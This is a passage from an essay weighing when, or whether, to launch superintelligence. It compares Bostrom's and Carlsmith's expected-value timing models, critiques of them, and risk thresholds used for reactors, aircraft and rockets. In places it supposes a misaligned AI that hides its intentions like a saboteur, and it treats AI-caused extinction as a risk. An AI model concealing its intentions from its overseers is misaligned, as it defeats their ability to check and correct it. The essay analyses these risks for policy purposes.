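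A simple example shows why, using invented numbers rather than Jones's. Suppose a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6 points, and a successful AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income adds 0.69 points, a year of life in the richer world is worth 8.3 points. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 percent.

Now suppose that the first doubling adds 0.5 points and each further doubling adds half as much as the last. A tenfold rise in income then adds only 0.9 points, and the break-even risk is 13 percent. Even unlimited wealth would add at most 1 point, so growth alone could not justify a risk above about 14 percent. But if the AI also doubled how long people live, the break-even risk would rise to 57 percent, because each extra year is worth nearly 7 points and extra years do not lose value as extra income does.

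Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but extend life only a little has much less reason to accept a moderate risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

### A pause just before launch

Bostrom's more detailed models drop the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system that is nearly ready to launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months after such a system exists, 25 percent a year for the following year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

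With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause in Bostrom's eight scenarios is between zero and 1.3 years. In the two scenarios where the system already exists, it is 1.3 years, which is when the second fast period ends. By then the risk has fallen to about 10 percent. The length of the pause therefore follows almost directly from the length he chose for the fast periods, and he had no data to base that choice on.

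These results favour something like a conditional pause, triggered when a system is ready for launch. Bostrom summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers a planner who could speed up development. At 20 percent risk, the best launch date is then 1.3 years from now in every scenario, even those in which superintelligence would otherwise be 20 years away. The planner would skip the earlier research and get to the fast period as soon as possible.

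That conclusion assumes that people can safely study a system that might be able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, and Scher and colleagues warn that a dangerous model is harder to control once it exists. If the fast period is dangerous, rushing towards it removes the time when people could still survive their mistakes.

Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but are little help in distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

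Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4 percent, and it doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good test results lead to an earlier launch. Bostrom acknowledges that the benefit also depends on whether the people in charge would act on a bad result.

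### How long a ban could be worth

At moderate risk, the best waits are a few years at most, whereas Scher and colleagues expect that their treaty might have to last for decades. The next table shows the longest ban that would be better than launching at once, generously assuming that the ban removes all of the risk. The figures were calculated with Bostrom's formulas and do not appear in his paper.

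| Assumptions | 10% risk | 20% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success brings 1,400 years of life | 4 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 5 years | 11 years | 21 years |
| The same as the first row, but ordinary medicine halves the death rate | 9 years | 19 years | 31 years |
| Success brings 60 years of life, 20 more than now | 14 years | 37 years | 92 years |

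In the first row, a ten-year ban at 20 percent risk would do more harm than good even if it led to a perfectly safe superintelligence. Under the model's assumptions, 22 percent of the people alive today would die during those ten years, more than the 20 percent expected to die from a launch now. Whether a long ban makes sense at moderate risk therefore depends mainly on how many people die while waiting and how much they would have gained from an earlier launch.

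Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. In reality, most people die in old age, and far fewer die in the near future than the model implies. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people, which is about a third of the number in the model.

With a death rate of 0.8 percent, a one-year delay at 20 percent risk is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a little over half a percentage point, instead of 1.9 points. If the death rate stayed at that level, the best wait at 10 percent progress would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. But the recommendation to launch within months comes largely from the assumption that deaths are spread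 evenly over time, and without it the bans in the first row of the table could be considerably longer.

The average also covers people whose interests conflict. By the waiting rule, if the current risk is 20 percent, someone with 10 years to live should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by at least about 8 percentage points, while for someone with 60 years to live about 1.3 points is enough. Bostrom notes that measures of social welfare in the public policy literature often give extra weight to the worst off. He argues that this weighting would shorten the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

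In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the paper's 1,400-year life expectancy seemed arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made it best to launch immediately in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his fuller models would not always favour an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years.

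The reader's claim is wrong even for the simple timing model. At 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, an unlimited lifespan would shorten the best wait only from 8.1 months to about 5 months. Cutting the years of life that success brings from 1,400 to 60 would have a much larger effect, lengthening the best wait to almost 11 years.

Another reader pointed out that the calculations apply the longer lifespan to everyone, but rich people or rich countries might get it first or keep it to themselves. If 1 person in 100 lived 1,400 years and the rest lived the usual 40, the average would be about 54 years and the break-even risk would be 25 percent, which is within the moderate range.

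Some people think that a life is roughly complete at about 70 and that later years add little. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer delay, because young people would then have a lot to lose from an early launch and old people little to gain. He rejects the view, arguing that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not show that people would value their thirteenth century of life as much as their first.

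Ordinary research or AI systems far weaker than superintelligence might help people live much longer. In that case, fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed. If medicine halved the yearly death rate in the simple model, the best wait at 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years.

Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a system is ready to launch. The best pause at 20 percent risk is then between 3.6 months and 3.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate, and up to 6.3 years with a 1.5 percent rate. Even people who hardly ever died would not wait very long in this model, because they discount the future and expect life after launch to be twice as good. Without discounting or the better quality of life, they would wait under this rule for as long as research was still making superintelligence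 safer.

He also imagines that scientists are confident they can cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than 10 years would today, and he thinks it might make sense to wait that long.

One of Bostrom's readers objected that he treats longevity medicine as a side case and never estimates how likely it is to succeed in the next few decades. The objection is fair, because the surgery analogy assumes there is no other treatment. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, people who die during a ban could still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He hoped that AI short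 of superintelligence might speed up the medical research, which he said would be a further reason to have any pause as late as possible. A ban that allowed medical AI to continue, as the MIRI treaty would in some cases, might bring much of the same benefit.

### Would the same sums justify killing most people?

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected by applying this to the 97 percent figure. Suppose somebody offered to kill 97 percent of people at random and give the rest lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so by the go/no-go rule the world should accept.

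Nearly everyone would find the offer monstrous. The commenter added that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the random killing would leave survivors who can have children and the gamble probably would not.

Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores fairness and diminishing returns, which his later models partly address. He also said there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also object to the very unequal result of a lottery in which most die and a few live for centuries, even if everyone had the same chance.

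The commenter replied that the problem also affects the later models, since they all allow some risk at launch. At 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, for example, the best launch date under the simple timing model carries an 18.6 percent chance that everyone dies. The model scores that launch the same as a plan that would certainly kill about 1.5 billion people and make everyone else live far longer.

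Bostrom is right that two actions can have the same expected value without being equally acceptable. But this weakens his own argument. If it matters how people come to die, a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify launching a system that may kill them. His contrast between killing and allowing progress is also less clear than it looks, since the developers would be the ones who choose to launch.

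The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome, but one reader worried that the owners of an obedient superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as living 1,400 good years is good, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

### Well-being and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper came as something of a shock, because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk. He objects to counting only people alive today, and finds it almost as striking that the models measure how long and how well people live but largely leave out what they want. He thinks an average person asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000 would not say 95 percent, 20 percent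 or even 1 percent, and that most people would think the question was mad.

Defenders of the models could say that people have not thought the question through. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he objects to taking a 95 percent risk of killing people in order to give them radical life extension. He is only guessing at the average answer, and people do accept dangerous operations when they are seriously ill. But most people alive today are not seriously ill, so they may reasonably feel that the surgery analogy doesn't apply to them.

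Häggström also complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population.

He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from particular assumptions. The paper does say that it considers only the interests of existing people and that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. But it also says that surgery for a fatal condition is the appropriate comparison, without any such qualification.

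A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had predicted that people would quote the paper in this loose way, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately.

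Even if only people alive today count, the models leave out some of what those people care about. Many want their children and grandchildren to have long lives, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom thinks love for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people would favor waiting for the sake of the young and young people would favor hurrying for the sake of the old. But Häggström points out that Bostrom considers only relatives who are already alive.

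The reader who recoded the model tested how the result changes if people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. Their life expectancy would be about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years for every combination of initial risk and yearly reduction that Bostrom tabulated.

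## Expected-value models that count future generations

In Bostrom's models, short waits are best at moderate risk because the models count only people alive today, many of whom would die during a delay. If people not yet born also count, extinction is a far greater loss because it prevents all later generations from existing. The descendants of people who die during a delay could still benefit from a later superintelligence, so the main harm from waiting becomes the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime.

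### What a percentage point of risk is worth

Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could last for one billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add 10 million years to its expected future. That would be worth a delay of nearly 10 million years.

On this view, delay loses a vast number of lives, but extinction is much worse. If the galaxies near ours contain 10¹³ stars and each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them means about 30 trillion fewer lives of 100 years each. But a delay of a thousand years would use up only a millionth of the time available.

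These figures assume that a life a million years from now matters as much as one today, that two galaxies full of people are exactly twice as good as one, and that nothing is lost if equally happy strangers replace everyone now alive. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions. For example, someone who discounts the future by 3 percent a year values all of it at about 33 present years, if life stays as good as it is now. For that person, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as losing about four months of life at today's standard.

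The 10-million-year figure also leaves out every other danger. Suppose that other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year, and that a superintelligence launched now would have an 80 percent chance of going well. Raising that chance to 81 percent would justify waiting only about 12 years, because beyond that the added risk of civilisation being destroyed before the launch would outweigh the gain.

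The 12 years would be the same whether the future after a successful launch lasted 10,000 years or a billion, because either kind of catastrophe loses all of it. A vast future makes the years before the launch unimportant in comparison, but does not by itself justify an extremely long delay.

### When to stop waiting

This reasoning leads to a simple rule. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence now would cause a catastrophe, and h the yearly chance that something else would. A launch after t years goes well only if civilisation survives until then and the launch itself succeeds, which has a probability of

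S(t) × (1 − x(t))

where S(t) is the chance of surviving for t years. Another year of waiting reduces S by the proportion h, but safety research during the year raises the chance of a successful launch. Waiting pays as long as that chance grows by a larger proportion than h, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

Research must reduce the risk, x, by more than h × (1 − x) each year. If h is 0.1 percent, the threshold is 0.09 percentage points when x is 10 percent, 0.08 when it is 20 percent and 0.07 when it is 30 percent. Bostrom's simple model requires a reduction about 24 times as large.

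If research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion g each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) as before, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

h/(r + h)

The table shows how long that takes when h is 0.1 percent.

| Proportional fall in risk each year | Risk at launch | Best wait at 10% risk | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0% | 10 years | 79 years | 119 years |
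| 10% | 0.9% | 22 years | 29 years | 33 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 0.04% | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 2.8 years |

At 10 percent progress, Bostrom's simple model never recommends waiting as long as five years. Counting future generations turns the waits into decades.

Unless progress is very slow, the starting risk has a fairly small effect on how long it is best to wait. At 10 percent progress, raising the risk from 10 to 30 percent lengthens the best wait by only about 10 years, whereas raising the rate of progress to 50 percent shortens it by 16 to 25 years. Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 10 or 30 percent may therefore agree about how long to wait, if they agree about how quickly research can help.

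How long it is best to wait also depends on whose survival matters to the people deciding. A government may be more likely to lose a war than humanity is to die out. If a government cares only about its own survival and puts its chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 percent a year, it would launch when that risk reached 8.7 percent. For humanity as a whole, it would be better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

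### Carlsmith's idealised slowdown

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, gives weight to present and future people. He thinks leaving out future people would be a "morally glaring omission". He first considers an idealised slowdown that would bind every developer, start and stop for good reasons, and have no side effects except the delay.

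He compares the fall in misalignment risk with two kinds of background risk. For individuals, he uses the actual death rate, about 0.75 percent a year, and thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent is too high. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent a century, a little higher than the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent. Even if a safe superintelligence removed both risks, a delay would be worthwhile as long as research lowered the misalignment risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

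The required fall in risk depends on how much weight future people get. At a misalignment risk of 20 percent, the rule above requires the risk to fall by 0.08 percentage points a year if only the survival of civilisation matters, and by 0.6 points if only people now alive matter. If the two get equal weight, the figure is about 0.34 points.

Carlsmith thinks such a fall would be "quite easy to achieve" for years, if not decades. He concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, and potentially quite a bit more. He has no measurements of safety progress to support this, but the threshold is low enough that even fairly unproductive research would meet it at first.

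His answer is shorter than most of those in the table because he expects the easiest discoveries to come first. For example, research might reduce the risk by 30 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year after that. A 20 percent risk would then fall to 3.4 percent after five years. Another year of research would remove only 0.07 percentage points, less than the roughly 0.1 points that other dangers would add, so launching then would be better than waiting.

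A company acting alone could not gain that much time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time for safety work there might be at different levels of political will. Strong international cooperation might provide 10 years and action by the American government 1 to 3 years, while a leading company might have only a 2 to 9 month lead. If the risk fell by 30 percent a year, a 20 percent risk would drop to about 15 percent after nine months and about 7 percent after three years.

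### Dangers that grow during a delay

Carlsmith's biggest doubt about his conclusion is that the world might become more dangerous during the slowdown. As AI systems below superintelligence spread, more people could learn to make biological weapons, and defences might not improve quickly enough. The next table shows how this added danger would change the best waiting time if research reduces the misalignment risk by 10 percent a year.

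| Yearly risk from other causes | Best wait at 10% risk | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 22 years | 29 years | 33 years |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every five years | 10 years | 13 years | 14 years |
| 1% throughout | 1.4 years | 8 years | 12 years |

If the background risk doubles every five years and an immediate launch carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the best wait is less than half as long but still more than a decade. Waiting that long would reduce the total chance of catastrophe, including other dangers in the meantime, to about 8.5 percent. Launching immediately would be best only if the background risk had already reached about 2.6 percent a year, or more than 20 percent a decade. If an immediate launch carried a 10 percent risk, the threshold would be about 1.2 percent a year.

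This assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers as soon as it arrived, so it may overstate the risk of waiting. Carlsmith expects that the years just after a successful launch could still be quite dangerous. For example, a superintelligence launched before 2040 might only halve that year's risk of an engineered pandemic.

If there is going to be a pause, rising danger is also a reason to start it early, because the most capable systems permitted would then be less useful for making weapons. This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry to a nearly finished system and pause there. Researchers may learn more from such a system, but more dangerous technology would be in circulation during the pause.

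The background risk could instead fall. AI tools that are not superintelligent might help detect outbreaks or develop vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that richer societies have good reason to spend more on safety, because giving up some consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to protect. In their model, the risk can rise as technology advances and then fall as people become willing to pay to reduce it. A ban that let the rest of the economy grow might keep much of this effect.

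### Conditions that are too strict

Carlsmith warns that some supporters of restraint talk as if it would be worthwhile at a misalignment risk of 1 percent or less, however slowly safety research progresses. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the first year of research removes 0.1 percentage points, almost exactly what the background risk adds. The best wait is then about seven months, and it achieves very little. If the risk falls by only 5 percent a year, launching at once is best.

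He also warns against very demanding conditions for resuming development, such as a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. How much harm such a condition would do depends on the research. The following figures again assume a starting risk of 20 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year:

- If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year indefinitely, the best wait is 29 years, and the total chance of catastrophe is 3.8 percent. A rule that forbade launch until the risk was 0.1 percent would mean waiting 50 years, for a total of 5 percent.
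- If research reduces the risk by 30 percent a year for five years and by 2 percent a year after that, a launch after five years gives a total of 3.8 percent. The same 0.1 percent rule would mean waiting about 180 years, for a total of more than 16 percent.
- In the second case, a limit of 0.01 percent would mean waiting nearly 300 years, for a total of about 25 percent. This would be worse than launching at once.

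A strict rule is therefore a mistake that does fairly little harm while research is going well but a lot if it stalls. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no risk threshold, so it is hard to tell which kind of mistake it might lead to. If it were read as demanding near-certainty, Carlsmith's objection would apply. If scientists could agree that a 1 percent risk met the condition, the Statement would fit the first, less harmful case quite well.

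### A ban that is never lifted

The concern for future generations that favours a long delay can also count against a permanent ban, because a ban would give up any benefits that only superintelligence could bring, whereas a delay would postpone them.

At a constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ban that removed all misalignment risk by the time it ended would be better than launching at once if it lasted less than about 105 years for a 10 percent misalignment risk, 220 years for 20 percent and 360 years for 30 percent. These limits are more than 20 times as long as those in Bostrom's simple model, but a permanent ban would still exceed them. At that background risk, civilisation has an even chance of ending within about 700 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000.

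Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a general version of this point. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, so a society that stopped all technological progress while its risk was above zero would eventually suffer one. They compare this to sending the world back to 1924 again and again. The yearly risk was perhaps lower then, but people would relive the past century's nuclear standoffs each time, and with enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe.

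"Existential Risk and Growth", by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, concludes that concern for long-term survival should usually be a reason to speed up technology. That conclusion applies only weakly to a ban on superintelligence. The paper's main result covers dangers that last as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, so faster progress reduces exposure to them. Misalignment is mostly a danger of the transition to superintelligence. If an experiment carries the same risk whenever people run it, running it sooner doesn't make them safer, and never running it avoids the risk altogether. The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, whereas a ban would stop one and let others continue.

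Civilisation might also make itself safe without superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes such as asteroids have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. This is hundreds of times lower than Carlsmith's figure for all causes other than AI, so almost all the non-AI danger comes from what people do. They could reduce it through measures such as arms control and better defences against disease.

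Whether a permanent ban makes sense then depends on how good a future humanity could have without superintelligence. If that future would be worth 90 percent as much as one with safe superintelligence, a permanent ban is better than launching at a risk of 20 or 30 percent, about equal to launching at 10 percent, and clearly worse than launching after research has reduced the risk to 1 percent. If it would be worth only half as much, launching is better even at 30 percent. People who mainly want their descendants to live roughly as people do now might choose 90 percent, and people who hope for an end to ageing or the settlement of other galaxies might choose 50 percent or less.

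Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that people could hold off forever, because restraint will be too imperfect in practice. He mentions a proposal to build only "tool AI", meaning systems that do not combine generality, autonomy and high capability, but suspects that people would give up more this way than its supporters hope. He regards both a global pause and tool AI as stages on the way to a safe superintelligence.

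### Whether a temporary pause would end

A government could intend a short pause and end up with a permanent ban. In 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. Something similar could happen with AI. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is not hiding its intentions, so developers might never be able to meet a demand for proof. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so governments might fear a sudden jump in AI ability if they lifted it. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, might also want to keep the pause.

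In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, some critics predicted terrible consequences. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on past restrictions of technology, collects several of their predictions. Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably fail in the long run without a "worldwide police state". Scott Alexander gave a world without advanced AI a more than 50 percent chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years.

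The essay replies that the United States built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023 because regulators made them uneconomic, while most of the economy went on growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. People have also largely kept human cloning and research on deliberately altering the climate closed for decades. None of these restrictions required a police state. The essay adds that a police state lasts only if each new generation believes in it, so it may be no more durable than ordinary regulation.

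This is a good answer to predictions of collapse, at least for a pause of 50 to 100 years. The essay acknowledges that most of its examples cover about 50 years and are a poor guide to what would happen over 1,000. AI might also be harder to restrict than nuclear power, because anyone can copy software and the rewards for breaking the rules may be greater.

But the nuclear example supports the critics' other point, that restrictions can last much longer than anyone planned. The essay concedes that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American growth. If a ban on AI lasted as long, the world might remain pleasant but lose most of what superintelligence could have offered.

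In the earlier case, research cuts the risk by 30 percent a year for five years. Suppose that governments then either lift the pause or make it permanent. The table shows how likely a permanent pause would have to be for an immediate launch to be better.

| Value of a future without superintelligence, compared with a safe one | 10% risk | 20% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 8% | 17% | 26% |
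| Worth half as much | 16% | 35% | 55% |

Someone who thinks humanity has little future without superintelligence should, at a 10 percent risk, reject the pause if it has even a 1 in 10 chance of becoming permanent. At a 30 percent risk, the same person should accept it unless that chance is more than about 1 in 4.

Governments could reduce the danger of a permanent pause by deciding in advance how the restrictions would end. Carlsmith recommends restraint in stages, with achievable requirements for moving to each new level of ability. Regulators would revise the requirements as they learned more, and might relax them if projects outside the agreement were catching up. He also suggests sunset clauses, mainly to prevent the institutions that run the system from entrenching their power. Governments would then have to renew the restrictions actively, so a pause could not become permanent through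 inaction.

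## Risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight

Governments regulate most dangerous industries by deciding beforehand how likely a given harm may be. If an activity exceeds that limit, they forbid it or demand changes. An expected-value model, by contrast, can accept a high chance of catastrophe if the gain from success is large enough. Scher and colleagues appeal to the regulatory practice when they call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

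The table below lists some well-known limits. The American reactor figures are from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British, aircraft and rocket limits. NASA's limit is from MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil. The last limit is from AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

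| Activity | Harm | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor | Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 a year | Goal |
| American reactor | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million a year | Goal |
| British nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Unacceptable above this level |
| Airliner | Any one type of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | Design guidance |
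| American rocket launch | Harm to the public | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Licensing limit |
| NASA crewed mission | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 per mission | NASA's own threshold |
| First atomic bomb test | Ignition of the atmosphere | 3 in 1 million, once | One scientist's personal limit |

### How regulators arrived at the numbers

For about twenty years, American regulators licensed reactors without estimating how likely an accident was. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required designs that could contain the consequences. Nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk until 1975, when a government study applied probabilistic risk assessment to reactors. In this method, engineers list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each link and combine the results. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile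 Island in Pennsylvania, two official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be.

The NRC's 1986 policy defined acceptable risk from nuclear plants relative to dangers that people already face. For someone living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer.

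The policy accounted for the benefits of nuclear power by also comparing it with coal and other ways of making electricity. Nuclear plants should be about as safe for society as these alternatives, or safer. In 1980, an advisory committee had estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 deaths for the same amount of electricity.

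The core damage figure came partly from working backwards from a tolerable number of accidents. In 1981 an industry group proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year so that the country's reactors together would have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only once in several decades. If 100 reactors each exactly met this goal, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 1 percent a year. The NRC left the figure out of its 1986 policy but endorsed it as a benchmark in 1990. The large-release figure was less successful because the NRC's staff never managed to define a large release. They concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals required, and the commission allowed them to stop work on a definition.

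According to the NRC history, neither figure is a requirement on reactor operators, although Behrens and Özcan describe both that way in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of four industries for the think tank International Center for Future Generations. In 1990 the commission decided that estimates of risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, so a plant's licence depends on compliance with detailed engineering rules. The NRC considers cost only for measures beyond what the law calls "adequate protection". To impose such a measure on an existing plant, it must find that the measure would make the public substantially safer and that the improvement is worth the expense.

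Aviation regulators also derived their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from a target accident rate, without weighing the value of a flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they aimed for less than one fatal accident caused by an aircraft's systems in every 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could cause such an accident and gave each an equal share of that risk.

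Passing a test doesn't alone show that a part is this reliable, so designers also need backups. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that the agency has since revised, no single failure should stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely, and catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". European guidance uses the same phrase. The training firm Sassofia (2024) explains that it means engineers do not expect the failure to happen even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. For example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour, the chance of it happening in that time is about 9 percent.

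Until 2016, the FAA limited the risk to the public from each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. It then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million.

NASA's limit for its crews is by far the loosest, and the MIRI essay puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches even higher, at nearly 1 percent. Astronauts know the odds and think the work is worth the risk. According to the essay, a well-run refinery rarely accepts more than about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a worker dying from any one hazard, which is close to an average American's risk of dying in a car crash.

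Koessler and colleagues find that regulators can choose a limit by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry's limits, or weighing costs against benefits. Most copy other industries. An exception is the International Maritime Organization, which worked out how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, using airline revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a full comparison of costs and benefits because no other industry promises similar benefits. They also think revenue would miss much of AI's value, such as advances in basic science.

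### A 10 to 30 percent risk compared with these limits

Most of the limits apply to a year or a single event, so a risk over a decade needs converting. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, a 20 percent chance is 2.2 percent, and a 30 percent chance is 3.5 percent.

The next table assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is also each person's yearly risk of dying in one. The aviation figure is for someone who spends the whole year in the air. If a fatal system failure happens once in 10 million flight hours, that person's risk is about 1 in 1,140 a year.

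| Risk over ten years | Risk per year | Compared with the British limit for a nuclear plant | Compared with a year spent in the air | NASA missions per year with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 105 times | 12 times | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 221 times | 25 times | 6.0 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 350 times | 40 times | 9.5 |

One objection, which the MIRI essay raises against its own comparison, is that the AI figure covers a whole field, whereas the industrial limits apply to one plant or one aircraft. This difference explains only part of the gap. If ten companies contributed equally to a risk of 2.2 percent a year, each company's share would still be 22 times the British limit.

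A more serious problem is that the harms are different in kind. Severe core damage may hurt nobody outside the plant if the containment building holds. Regulators usually demand much lower probabilities for accidents that could kill many people at once, but they disagree about how much lower. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

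Even the loosest of these limits becomes far stricter when it is extended to everyone on Earth. A 1 in a million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths averages 0.001 deaths a year. To keep the average that low, an accident that kills 8 billion people would need a probability below 1 in 8 trillion a year. No policy, including a ban, could meet that limit, since Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 1 in 1,000. Extending the industrial rules this way shows how seriously regulators take large accidents, but it can't produce a usable limit for extinction.

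The probabilities also come from different kinds of evidence. Airlines have flown for billions of hours and engineers can test a valve until it breaks, but the 10 to 30 percent range comes from judgement. Sabotage is the part of reactor safety that most resembles misalignment, because a misaligned AI that hides its intentions is more like a saboteur than a faulty valve. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

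Finally, the benefits differ, because a town without a nuclear plant can get its electricity elsewhere, but no available alternative would provide what optimists expect from superintelligence. The comparison is therefore strongest for people who expect large but ordinary benefits, such as faster economic growth.

### Limits for risks to the whole planet

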